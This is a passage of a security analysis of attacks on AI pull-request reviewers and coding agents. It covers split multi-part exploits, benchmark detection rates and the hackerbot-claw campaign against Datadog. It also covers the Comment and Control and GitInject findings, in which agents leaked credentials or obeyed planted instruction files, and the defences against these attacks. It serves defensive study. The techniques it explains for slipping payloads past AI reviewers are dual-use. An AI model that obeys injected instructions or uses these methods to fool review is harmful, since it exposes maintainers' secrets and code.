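An exploit fails against a program that won't start, so without the condition on *F*(*S*₋ⱼ), a part could count as necessary merely because removing it breaks the software. The software must also work and resist the exploit at every stage before the last part is merged.

If an attack needs all its parts, rejecting any one of them stops it, at least until the contributor finds another way to get that part in. A reviewer who misses the first two parts can still stop the attack by rejecting the third.

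Two people independently judged whether each part looks innocent, which the test doesn't show. They also judged whether the exploit matched the claimed harm. They agreed on 94.1% of their initial labels and rejected any case they couldn't settle.

### Detection one pull request at a time

Wang and colleagues presented every attack in four ways. The first put the whole attack in one pull request. The second split it into parts, each in its own pull request. The third placed 16 harmless pull requests among the parts. In the fourth, each part shared a pull request with harmless work, under a description that plausibly covered both. The harmless work came from the project's history. All four versions left the same vulnerability in the software.

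The reviewers were Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot code review and Alibaba's open-source OpenCodeReview, each with two models. They examined each pull request against the current repository and could use their normal tools to look up its history. An attack counted as detected if at least one finding correctly identified the planted harm and tied it to a pull request that carried part of the attack.

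| Model and reviewer | Whole attack in one | Split | Split, among 16 harmless ones | Split, parts combined with harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Copilot | 64% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Copilot | 61% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 55% | 46% |
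| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 34% | 29% |

Even the best system missed about a fifth of the attacks when it was shown the whole attack. Splitting alone never lowered detection and raised it by at most five percentage points. But a split attack gives the reviewer several chances to notice something, so these results don't show that one part is as easy to spot as the whole. If a reviewer had an independent 26% chance of flagging each of three parts, it would flag at least one of them in 1 − 0.74³, or about 59%, of attacks. That is close to the 60% that OpenCodeReview achieved with Haiku. The extra chances may therefore offset a large drop in detection per review, but the published rates are for whole attacks, so they can't show whether this happened.

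Compared with splitting alone, placing harmless pull requests among the parts lowered detection by 5 to 13 points, and combining the parts with harmless work lowered it by 10 to 18. In Claude Code, Sonnet led Haiku by 12 points on whole attacks but by only 1 point when harmless pull requests came between the parts. A stronger model is still worth having, since Sonnet kept an 11-point lead in the last column, but a project can't assume that the model's advantage on single pull requests will hold for a long sequence.

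The description may explain part of the fall in the last column. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI reviewer may reject a code change under one description and approve the same change under another. In tests reported in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), persuasive descriptions also raised approval, and removing the description and commit text restored detection in most cases.

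### How far to trust these rates

Each system reviewed each version of an attack once. With 208 attacks, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the difference between 65% and 66% could easily be due to chance. The drops in the last two columns are more convincing because they appear in all six systems.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the models under test, also judged whether each review had found the attack. It judged the reviews without information about which system had written them, which reduces the risk of favouritism. Wang and colleagues labelled a sample themselves, but they give no figure for how often their labels matched the model's.

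A more serious gap is that the results include no false-positive rate, so a maintainer can't tell whether the reviewer that caught 79% of the attacks also flagged, say, half of the harmless pull requests. Wang and colleagues could presumably have calculated this rate from the harmless pull requests they placed among the attacks.

The benchmark is also narrow. Of its 208 attacks, 195 are on Python projects and 13 are on a TypeScript project, and two of the ten projects, Pretix and Django, account for 106. About 95% of the attacks have only two or three parts. All of them are constructed, mostly by an AI agent, so the benchmark only measures what reviewers miss among attacks that such an agent can devise. Wang and colleagues' example is an attack in the style of the XZ Utils backdoor, which came to light in 2024. The benchmark reproduces the scattered code changes, but not the way the person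 behind that backdoor first became a trusted maintainer of the project.

### Reviewing the whole sequence at once

If the problem is that a reviewer never sees all the parts together, the obvious solution is to submit them together. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving the reviewer every pull request in a release period as one input. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 in all three tools and varied the number of harmless pull requests from 0 to 24.

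| Tool | One at a time, none harmless | One at a time, 24 harmless | All at once, none harmless | All at once, 24 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 60% | 50% | 56% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 60% | 67% | 22% |
| Copilot | 62% | 54% | 61% | 22% |

The tools detected 16 to 22% of attacks when given the attack's pull requests and 24 harmless ones in a single input. They detected 50 to 60% when they reviewed the same pull requests one at a time. These differences are much larger than chance would explain.

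The combined review closes the reading difference for a split payload because every part is in R and in the same input. In the earlier formula, *r* rises to 1, but *j*, the check's success with what it reads, falls so far that the product is much lower than before. Showing a check more content is the right remedy for an unopened image, but it made the result worse here.

Wang and colleagues don't claim to know what happens inside the model. One possible cause is that the harmless changes draw its attention away from the harmful ones. Another is that the combined review gets less effort, because it is one attempt at about 27 pull requests, while the ordinary procedure makes a separate attempt at each. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A fair test would give the combined review as much computing time as the separate reviews used in total.

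Until someone runs that test, a project shouldn't replace its ordinary reviews with one large review before each release. It could add the large review as a second check, since catching 16% of attacks would still help, but only if the maintainers can tolerate the false alarms.

### Why more history didn't help by itself

A reviewer that handles one pull request at a time can still check the earlier parts of a harmful change, because they are already in the repository when the last part arrives. The reviewer can open the files those parts changed and use the version history to see who made each change, when, and the author's stated reason.

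Wang and colleagues tested how much that history helps by disabling the commands that read it while leaving the current files available. With 16 harmless pull requests among the parts, detection fell from 55% to 44% in OpenCodeReview, from 65% to 61% in Claude Code and from 56% to 52% in Copilot. History seems to help somewhat, though the two four-point differences could be due to chance. It helps only if the reviewer looks in the right place, and the last pull request may contain nothing that points to a change made a month earlier.

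Research on ordinary code review also suggests that giving a model more material isn't enough. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) asked eight models to find problems that human reviewers had raised in real pull requests. All eight did best with the diff and a short summary, and got worse as Kumar added related code and then information about tests. Kumar attributes this to diluted attention, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. Only one of the 350 pull requests in the dataset was a security fix, so the result is at best indirect evidence about attacks.

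Which material a reviewer gets probably matters more than how much. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that poorly matched code fragments gave a reviewer practically no help, and favours agents that look up what they need during the review. But a reviewer can also fail to look up what it needs. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested CodeRabbit on 31 pull requests with known vulnerabilities. It identified the vulnerability in 16 of the 24 cases where the necessary evidence was in files the pull request touched, but in none of the seven where the evidence was elsewhere in the repository.

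### Keeping and linking security evidence

Wang and colleagues call for reviewers that "explicitly retrieve, link, and maintain" security evidence as a repository changes, but they didn't build or test one. Such a reviewer might record each merged pull request that weakened a safeguard, along with the location and what the change now allows. When a later pull request touched the same feature, the reviewer would retrieve those records and examine the combined effect. In the example with three safeguards, it would already have records of the first two removals when the third arrived, so it wouldn't have to search for them among 24 harmless changes.

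The best evidence for retrieving material this way comes from PRGuard, a reviewer that Chen and colleagues built. PRGuard first uses fixed rules to collect related code, such as functions that call the changed one and similar functions that perform a check the new code may lack. Its model then proposes an explanation of a specific vulnerability, and a separate step tests each link in that explanation against the code. PRGuard blocks the pull request only if the code supports the whole explanation.

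Using DeepSeek v4-pro, PRGuard identified 22 of the 31 vulnerabilities, compared with CodeRabbit's 16. CodeRabbit blocked slightly more of the pull requests (24 against 22), but in 8 of them it didn't identify the vulnerability. This is dangerous because a maintainer may fix the problem it reported and then merge the rest. The difference was proportionally larger in the 14 cases where a required safeguard was missing, of which PRGuard identified 9 and CodeRabbit 3. These cases resemble the last step of a split attack, when earlier pull requests have removed the safeguards and there is no line of code to object to.

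PRGuard, running on another model, had itself discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities, so the comparison may favour it. It also reviews each pull request separately, so its results support the retrieval half of the proposal but not the idea of linking evidence over time.

False alarms would be a problem too. On a wider set of 63 harmful and 50 harmless pull requests, PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked 49 of the harmful ones and 4 of the harmless ones. If 10 in 10,000 pull requests were harmful, it would block about 8 harmful and 800 harmless ones at those rates, a precision of 1%. The harmless set consisted of security fixes, which may look more suspicious than everyday changes, so precision could be higher in practice. A reviewer that also kept a record of suspicions from earlier pull requests would probably raise even more alarms.

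Better memory also wouldn't have been enough in one case that Wang and colleagues describe. An application let users mark a browser as trusted. One change kept that trust in place after a password reset, and another made it last longer. Together, they let a thief keep using a stolen cookie after the owner had reset the password. The AI reviewer described both changes correctly, but called them deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience and reported no problem.

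The reviewer lacked a rule that a password reset must end every trusted session. A project can write such a rule as an automatic test that resets a password and then tries the old cookie. The test runs on the merged software, so its result doesn't depend on how the attacker divides the change. The test also needs the protection described earlier for scanner settings, or a contributor could weaken it in another pull request.

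*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 33 vulnerable changes that a default AI review had accepted. Required static analysis caught 20 of them, a root-cause check caught 23, and running the known exploit caught 29. No genuine repair was rejected. Maintainers rarely have an exploit for an undiscovered flaw, so they have to start from the properties they care about most. I expect a few tests of those properties to help more than a long archive of an AI reviewer's notes.

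### Split instructions for coding agents

An instruction for a coding agent can also arrive in parts, but the leave-one-out test has to be adapted for this case. An exploit against an application usually gives the same result every time, while an agent may follow an instruction in one session and ignore it in the next. *H* therefore becomes a rate, and the tester has to compare many sessions with and without each part. As with the ten runs in the Ghostcommit tests, the strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how often the complete instruction works. Ten clean sessions without one part are good evidence that the part was necessary if the complete instruction works in 30% of sessions, but almost no evidence if it works in only 5%.

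An instruction split across several pull requests may be easier to review than an application attack split the same way. The check proposed for Ghostcommit collects instruction files with everything they refer to, so it also brings together parts that arrived separately. If one pull request adds a page of build notes and another makes AGENTS.md refer to that page a month later, the second review includes both files in full.

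The collection should usually be far shorter than 27 pull requests, so harmless material is less likely to hide the payload, although nobody has measured this. The check still doesn't cover files outside the collection. While working, an agent may come across part of an instruction in a code comment or an error message, which the check would not have examined together with AGENTS.md.

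## Datadog's AI review of incoming contributions

The split attacks in the previous section came from researchers, but Datadog's AI reviewer has been used against a real attacker. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and checks them with a system called BewAIre. On 27 February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw opened two malicious pull requests in one of the company's public repositories, then tried to manipulate an AI agent in another.

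Almost everything known about BewAIre's performance comes from Datadog's own engineers. The company also has a commercial interest in the approach, which it offers to customers in preview as *Malicious PR protection*.

### From repository event to alert

Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, described the first version in 2025. One model read each diff, classified it as benign or malicious, and gave a written reason. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe a later version with two stages:

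1. GitHub reports an event, such as a new pull request or a push.
2. BewAIre extracts the diff, puts it in a standard form and adds context, such as the author and the type of repository.
3. A cheap model labels the change suspicious or benign. If the label is benign, the process ends.
4. A stronger model investigates suspicious changes. It can open other files, check dependencies and look up the contributor's history. It can also find a commit that a later one reverted, which the final diff wouldn't show.
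5. A malicious verdict and its written reason go to Datadog's security team as an alert.

The second stage can only remove flags. If the first model flags a share *d*₁ of malicious changes and the second confirms a share *d*₂ of those, the detection rate is *d*₁ × *d*₂. False positives multiply in the same way. If the first model flags 5% of harmless changes and the second confirms 1% of those, only 0.05% raise an alert. The second stage cannot recover an attack that the first model misses, so Doutre and colleagues made the first model flag changes more readily. That model had also accepted web domains that resembled Datadog's own, so an ordinary program now helps it by comparing every domain in the diff with a list of lookalikes.

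Very large diffs don't fit in a model's context window. BewAIre splits them into pieces, preferably between files, reviews each one, and keeps the most severe verdict, so if one piece out of seven is judged malicious, the whole change is too. This keeps a payload from being buried in harmless code, but a payload split between two pieces may look harmless in both. BewAIre also limits the number of pieces, and Lamb and colleagues don't explain what happens to any text beyond the limit.

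### The two pull requests

hackerbot-claw claimed to be an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments by the account across nine repositories in four days. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a security advisory, rated the campaign's severity as high.

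In Datadog's case, the payload was in the name of a new documentation file. One of the repository's workflows pasted the names of changed files into a shell script, so the shell treated part of this name as a command to download and run the attacker's code. SQL injection exploits the same kind of mistake. Sharma (2026) adds in *hackerbot-claw* that the attacker started the workflow by commenting on the pull request, which any GitHub user could have done.

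| Time (UTC), 27 February | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:26:25 | The first pull request opens |
| 05:26:42 | The workflow runs the command, which fails |
| 05:26:58 | BewAIre raises an alert |
| 05:44:30 | The second pull request opens |
| 05:44:45 | The workflow runs the new command |
| 05:46:45 | The attacker pushes a harmless commit to a new branch |
| 07:28:24 | A triage agent receives the first malicious issue |
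| 07:42:25 | The triage agent receives the second |
| 16:28:00 | Datadog merges a fix |

BewAIre raised its alert only 33 seconds after the first pull request opened, but the workflow had run the command 16 seconds before the alert. Datadog then had almost 18 minutes to respond before the second attempt, which succeeded even though BewAIre flagged it too. Both alerts were correct, but neither stopped an attempt because the workflow didn't wait for BewAIre's verdict.

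Both stages identified the attack. The cheap model decoded the command in the file name, and the investigating model also found that the account was seven days old and had no followers. Sharma, whose company sells a tool that blocks such downloads, says Datadog fixed the problem within nine hours, but according to Datadog's timeline, the fix came eleven hours after the first pull request.

### Why the attacker could do so little

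The exposed workflow had permission to write to the repository and to pull requests because it needed to update files and post comments. The attacker used that permission to push a branch. Datadog's organisation-wide rules prevented anything worse by requiring a pull request for every change to a main branch, restricting who can change tags, and stopping workflows from creating or approving pull requests. Hamsen and colleagues also found no critical secrets that the attacker could have accessed.

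The rule on tags is easy to overlook. In a 2025 attack on tj-actions, a widely used set of GitHub workflow components, the attacker pointed every version tag at a malicious commit, so even projects set to use an old version received the malicious code.

The same campaign compromised Trivy, a popular vulnerability scanner whose project had weaker limits. According to Sharma, hackerbot-claw stole a personal access token from one of Trivy's workflows and used it 19 minutes later to push a commit straight to the repository. The token also let the attacker make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file to an extension marketplace. A token that expired when the workflow job ended would probably have been useless after 19 minutes. Datadog has been replacing long-lived tokens with short-lived ones that carry only the permissions a job needs.

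### The triage agent's two refusals

About two hours after the first pull request, the account filed two issues in Datadog's main agent repository (a monitoring program, not an AI agent). A workflow there uses Claude to read each new issue and assign it to a team. The account used the issues to tell Claude to ignore its instructions and, among other things, label every open issue and edit CODEOWNERS. Claude refused both times and reported the attempts.

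Unlike the first two attacks, these came through issues. Datadog says that pull requests and pushes trigger BewAIre, but doesn't say that the tool examined the issues.

Hamsen and colleagues conclude that the workflow "was not vulnerable to prompt injection". Two refusals can't establish that, any more than ten clean runs could in the Ghostcommit tests. Their own post cites test results in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6. Against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% after only ten. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be

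*q* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*),

where *P* is the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts. That gives about 0.24% for Opus and 8.4% for Haiku. Even Haiku would refuse two in a row about 84% of the time, and anyone can open another issue for free.

Datadog's fallback argument is stronger. Even if the attacker had run code through this workflow, they couldn't have used it to reach sensitive secrets, create pull requests or put code in the repository.

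The bot also attacked an AI reviewer in a project called ambient-code by replacing CLAUDE.md with instructions to commit a change and post a fake approval. Sharma reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both times and warned the maintainers not to merge. He credits the workflow's restricted list of commands as a second layer of protection, since it excluded file edits and commits. But the list allowed comments, so only the model's refusal prevented the fake approval.

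### Datadog's published rates

For the 2025 version, Lamb and colleagues report an accuracy above 99.3% and a false-positive rate of 0.03% on a set of "hundreds" of pull requests. They also report a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes that pass. Since that share is 99.97%, the detection rate must be above about 87%.

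That estimate is unreliable because a few hundred pull requests are too few to measure a rate of 3 in 10,000. The false-positive figure may come from the months when Datadog ran BewAIre on live pull requests and checked its alerts by hand.

Doutre and colleagues report that, in the newer test of 690 diffs, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false positives from 17 to 0. Those percentages correspond to 18 errors before and 1 after, so each version missed one attack, and the entire gain in accuracy came from removing false positives. Readers can't calculate the detection rate because the post doesn't include the number of malicious diffs. With one miss, the rate would be 95% if there were 20 malicious diffs and 99.5% if there were 200.

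Zero false positives in fewer than 700 harmless diffs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. At Datadog's volume, that would mean about 40 false alarms a week, compared with 3 at the earlier rate of 0.03%, which the security team could tolerate.

Doutre and colleagues also report a 95.5% detection rate on malicious software packages, but a whole package is a different input from a diff. A bigger concern for both sets of results is that Lamb and colleagues wrote known false positives into the model's instructions and don't mention keeping a separate set of examples for the final test. Datadog's security testers also tried to fool BewAIre with prompt injections, but the company hasn't published how often they succeeded. I'd want to know that before relying on BewAIre against hostile text.

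### Author names and signatures

BewAIre gives its models the author of each change, but Git records whatever author name and email address the committer enters. The malicious tj-actions commit named Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies, as its author. When Datadog ran BewAIre on that commit, its written explanation listed the missing signature as a warning sign.

Datadog requires signed commits from people and bots. A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the commit, but the project must still check that the key belongs to the expected person or bot. Without that check, the author name is only the contributor's claim, and a reviewer shouldn't treat a change more leniently because of it. A program can verify the signature and give the model the result, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the name is genuine. Requiring signatures prevents simple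 impersonation, but a dishonest colleague or someone with a stolen key can still produce a valid one.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University published "Comment and Control", a set of attacks on AI agents that read GitHub text. Anthropic's security reviewer and GitHub's Copilot agent leaked credentials, and Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own API key in a comment. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the Anthropic and Google agents started automatically when the attacker's text arrived, while Copilot started only after someone assigned it the issue.

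The vendors confirmed the findings and made modest fixes. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, according to Techzine, and forbade one command. Google added warnings to the model's instructions. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the architecture, and had already announced plans to restrict which secrets a workflow receives and where it can connect. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic's and Google's agents kept their broad access to tools, so a modified attack could still work in principle, though he hadn't tried to fully bypass Anthropic's fix.

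The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies had issued a public advisory, which left users of older versions without a warning. The documentation for Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* now restricts the tool to trusted pull requests because it isn't hardened against prompt injection. This restriction excludes code from strangers, which most needs a security review.

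### GitInject's live tests

In *GitInject* (June 2026), Jafar Isbarov and colleagues attacked agents in real GitHub workflows, using their own temporary repositories. Live tests matter because simulators can miss attacks that work on GitHub. Of 14 such attacks, one popular simulator missed 10 and two others missed all 14, partly because they didn't reproduce the credentials that a real workflow leaves on its machine.

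The researchers tried 11 attacks on workflows built around Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, another coding agent. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Excluding an attack that only runs up the owner's bill, six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text of a pull request or issue, but seven of the nine followed the instructions in both attacks that arrived in an instruction file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted those two attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the seven that didn't, so using a newer model isn't a dependable fix.

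In one attack, which stole no credentials and ran no commands, the pull request contained a security flaw and an instruction file that made this kind of flaw out of scope for the review. Claude failed to report the flaw, although it did report it when the file was absent. Ten reworded versions of the file had the same effect. However, each main test had only five runs, and five failures in a row are compatible with a detection rate of up to 43%.

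The Claude result may also be out of date. *fix* (mahangu, 2026), a proposed change to Anthropic's GitHub Action, reports that by late April the Action replaced a CLAUDE.md at the top of the repository with the target branch's copy. The Action still used the contributor's copies in subfolders, which the proposal would also replace.

*GitInject* also compares defences, using nine attacks and five harmless review tasks.

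| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't save the repository token during checkout | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| The three measures above together | 2 | 4 |
| Don't let the agent merge | 9 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| The three measures together, for trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

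The first defence takes one line of configuration and removes no functionality, so every project should use it. A ban on merging stopped none of the nine attacks, because a leak or a misleading review does its damage before the merge. Running the reviewer only for trusted authors stopped all nine, but left everyone else's pull requests without a review. With the three easy measures in place, two attacks still worked: the misleading pull request description and the one that inflated the bill.

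### Building a reviewer that can fail safely

Microsoft describes the pattern these systems share, in which untrusted text goes into a prompt and the workflow acts on the model's output. An AI reviewer has to read strangers' text, so its designer should assume that the text will sometimes manipulate the model, and limit what the workflow can do in response.

The model should run in a job with no repository token, other secrets or write access, and a later step without a model should post the result. In a sample workflow from Hamsen and colleagues, Claude can read one file and edit another, and only the final step explicitly receives the GitHub token. However, the sample omits the one-line setting from the table, so the checkout step also saves a token in the repository folder, where only the limits on Claude's tools protect it. The model provider's API key also needs protection, because in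 one GitInject attack Gemini recovered its own key from the program that had started it. Running the reviewer without a shell blocks that method, and a separate service can hold the key and make the calls to the model. This isolation prevents stolen credentials and unauthorised commits, but an attack can still produce a false "no problems found" or run up a bill, which Isbarov and colleagues put at up to $1.11 for each attack on Opus 4.7.

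Datadog advises writing contributor text to a structured file and telling the model to read that file, which keeps the text separate from the workflow's own instructions. The model may still follow instructions in the text, for the reasons David C gives, so this only makes attacks less likely to succeed. It is probably more important to keep the contributor's instruction files out of the AI reviewer's guidance. Anthropic recommends placing the target branch at the top of the workspace and the contributor's branch in a subfolder. Claude Code normally loads instruction files from subfolders it works in, so a maintainer should test this arrangement with a harmless instruction before relying on it. Neither measure helps against a malicious file that someone has already merged.

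A fair test of the marking needs a control, so a maintainer can compare the reviewer's verdicts on a pull request with and without an added instruction. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) used the same method. It replayed 43 attacks found on GitHub against five models, then ran each item again without its hidden text. It counted an action as obedience only if the hidden text had caused it.

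The model's output should have a fixed format, because injected text can pass through the model into whatever reads its answer. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports this problem in a workflow that labels issues for OpenAI's Codex, where a later script used the model's answer. Datadog's sample accepts only three answers and stops on anything else. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so leaking a 128-bit key this way would take at least 81 runs. A free-text field has no such limit. The output of Datadog's triage agent included a free-text explanation that went to Slack, and the attacker tried to fill it with a story. People need explanations, and BewAIre's are useful, but a workflow should show them as plain text and never pass them to another program. A fixed format can't stop a manipulated model from choosing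 "benign", which is a valid answer.

For that reason, the model's approval shouldn't be enough to merge a pull request. The project should block the merge if either the model or a fixed rule flags a problem. A successful injection can stop the model from flagging the pull request but has no effect on the rule, provided the rule comes from the target branch. A rule that allows only letters, digits, dots, hyphens, underscores and slashes in file names would have flagged both of hackerbot-claw's pull requests to Datadog. The earlier checks for invisible characters, compiled programs and changed instruction files can work in the same way. Fixed rules miss whatever their authors didn't anticipate, and catching the flaw that Claude overlooked in GitInject would have required either a specific scanner rule or an attentive person.

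Blocking the merge wouldn't have stopped the command at Datadog, because the workflow ran it before any merge. The company had to fix the workflow itself. According to Sharma, the fix lets only members and owners start the workflow, and passes file names so that the shell treats them as text. In eight workflow files, it also limits the token to reading repository contents.

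## What human reviewers see in a diff

Projects rely on people to notice what fixed rules miss. ASSET, the research group behind Ghostcommit, surveyed 6,480 pull requests from a 90-day period in 300 of the most active public repositories. According to NSFOCUS, 73% of the merged pull requests reached the default branch without substantive review by a person or a bot. Hyrax concludes that an unreviewed pull request with a PNG and a plausible change to AGENTS.md is "typical".

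### What the 73% figure covers

Neither account explains what ASSET counted as substantive. NSFOCUS gives the percentage as a share of merged pull requests, while Hyrax's wording suggests a share of the whole sample. Sampling error is a smaller worry, because the margin would be only about five percentage points either way even if each repository counted as a single observation.

Other measurements vary widely depending on how they define review. Graphite, which sells code review software, analysed pull requests merged by active committers since 2023. It reported that 13% had no review at all (*13% of PRs are merged without review*) and 65% were approved with minimal comments (*PRs merged after minimal review*). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a single software company and counted a review as substantive if it included a comment written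 by a person.

| Source | Pull requests | What was missing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 300 active public repositories | Substantive review by a person or bot | 73% |
| Graphite | Merged by active committers | Any review | 13% |
| Graphite | Merged by active committers | More than minimal comments | 65% |
| He and colleagues | One company, by April 2026 | Any human review | 32% |
| He and colleagues | One company, by April 2026 | A review with a human-written comment | 79% |

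GitHub lets a project require an approving review before each merge. The reported 73% doesn't separate projects with that rule from those without it, so it doesn't measure how well the rule works. A reviewer can satisfy the rule by clicking "approve" without comment, and ASSET may not have counted such approvals as substantive review. If so, a project could require review for every change and still have a rate near 73%.

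Hyrax's word "typical" is also too strong for contributions from strangers. An outsider can't merge their own pull request on GitHub, so someone with write access has to accept it. In busy repositories, many of the unreviewed pull requests presumably come from maintainers merging their own work or bots updating dependencies.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects, found that contributors with less ownership of the code got faster approvals and lighter reviews than core members did. This may be because newcomers send smaller changes, such as typo fixes. But an attacker can also send a small change, such as a new paragraph in AGENTS.md.

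### What the review page leaves closed

GitHub's diff page doesn't show reviewers everything by default. A project can mark files as generated by setting the `linguist-generated` attribute in its `.gitattributes` file. These files are then "hidden by default in diffs", and a reviewer has to click to load each one. thoughtbot's *Automatically Collapse Generated Files in GitHub Diffs* explains why a team would want this. In a project built with the Unity game engine, the team marked five types of machine-written file, which made the diff much shorter.

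The page handles other kinds of content differently.

| Content | What the reviewer sees at first | What to open to see what an agent would read |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file | A closed entry with the file's name | The diff, then the whole file |
| Lock file (exact dependency versions) | Often a closed entry, because GitHub treats many lock files as generated | The diff |
| Very large diff | A closed entry, or nothing beyond GitHub's size limits | The file in a local copy |
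| Compiled program | A notice that a binary file changed | The source, after rebuilding the program to compare |
| PNG or JPG image | The picture, often reduced to fit | The picture at full size |
| Markdown file | The changed source lines, with an option to show formatted text | The whole file as source |
| Pull request description | Formatted text | The raw text, through the edit view or GitHub's API |

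GitHub normally displays PNG images in a diff, so anyone who scrolled down to Ghostcommit's image could have read the instruction. NSFOCUS, however, says that an image appears only as a binary file in the diff and that reviewers typically don't open it. Hyrax thinks a person might click on a new diagram out of curiosity. Neither cites any observation of reviewers, so it is unclear how many people would have looked.

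The diff of a Markdown file shows the changed lines and a few lines around them, while the agent loads the whole file. A reviewer who sees a new sentence such as "apply the release steps to every task" needs to know what the release steps are, and these may be 200 lines further up. The command `git show COMMIT:AGENTS.md`, with the commit's hash in place of `COMMIT`, prints the complete file. It doesn't reveal invisible characters, so the code-point check is still necessary.

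A pull request can change `.gitattributes` because the file is in the repository, so a project should review changes to it separately, as it would for a scanner's ignore list. A project can also set `linguist-generated=false` for its instruction files to keep their diffs visible. One `.gitattributes` file in Chromium's online code archive does this for generated Go code, with a note that people must review changes to the comments and examples in it.

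Reviewers can also lose track of what changed in a pull request when its history is rewritten. Suppose someone reviews version 1 on Monday, and on Wednesday the contributor moves the work onto a newer copy of the main branch, edits one line of AGENTS.md and force-pushes the result, which replaces the old history. A direct comparison of the two versions now shows the edited line among everything that other people merged in between. *Recovering Revisions of Pull Requests with Altered History* (Sun, Randrianaina and colleagues, 2026) calls this diff conflation and offers a GitHub Action that detects force-pushes and removes the unrelated changes. Without such a tool, rereading the full instruction file is safest.

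### Hidden text in descriptions

People and agents most obviously receive different text in a pull request's formatted description. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* measured how often anyone exploits this. After filtering out routine machine markers, the researchers found hidden text in 3.4% of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. They confirmed 43 attacks, 39 in issues and 4 in pull requests.

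The study found about one confirmed attack for every 114,000 items with hidden text, so a hidden comment alone is very weak evidence of an attack. Many hidden comments come from the project's own templates, which often contain notes for whoever fills them in. The study didn't examine instruction files in diffs, so it doesn't measure how often attackers use them.

### How often people find planted vulnerabilities

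The controlled experiments on human reviewers predate today's coding agents and concern vulnerabilities in code. In 2021, Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 146 developers to review a change that failed to check data from outside the program. They then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, but 60 participants (41%) still couldn't find it. Of the 146 participants, 41 had less than three years of professional experience, so at least 19 of the 60 had three years or more.

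Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether asking reviewers to look for security problems helps them find vulnerabilities. They put two vulnerabilities from OWASP's list of major web risks into one code change. Two security engineers found both without being told what they were, which confirmed that a specialist could find them in the material provided. They then gave the change to 150 participants. Some received ordinary review instructions, and others were also told to focus on security, with or without a checklist.

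Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the change, brought no significant further improvement. The main obstacle seems to have been that reviewers weren't thinking about security. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) similarly found, through interviews and a survey, that most developers didn't mention security until asked.

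Someone who opens AGENTS.md expecting documentation is probably much like a participant given ordinary instructions, so reminding them that the file controls a program with shell access might help a lot. But none of these participants reviewed instructions for an agent, so the eightfold improvement may not carry over. Looking for a missing input check is also more familiar than imagining how a model will interpret a sentence.

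Evidence from real projects is less direct. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) found 614 security-related comments in reviews from the OpenStack and Qt projects, less than 1% of all comments. Race conditions, crashes and resource leaks accounted for almost three quarters of them. These are mostly accidents that make software unreliable, so reviewers' success in finding them is weak evidence of how well they would catch deliberate deception. The study also can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many defects received no comment.

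*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 Chromium OS reviews that had caught a security defect with 374 that had missed one. The researchers chose the reviews by their outcome, so these numbers don't give a detection rate. They found that reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when the review took longer, and less likely when the change covered more directories. That is a good reason to require contributors to submit changes to instruction files separately from other work.

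### Reviewer load

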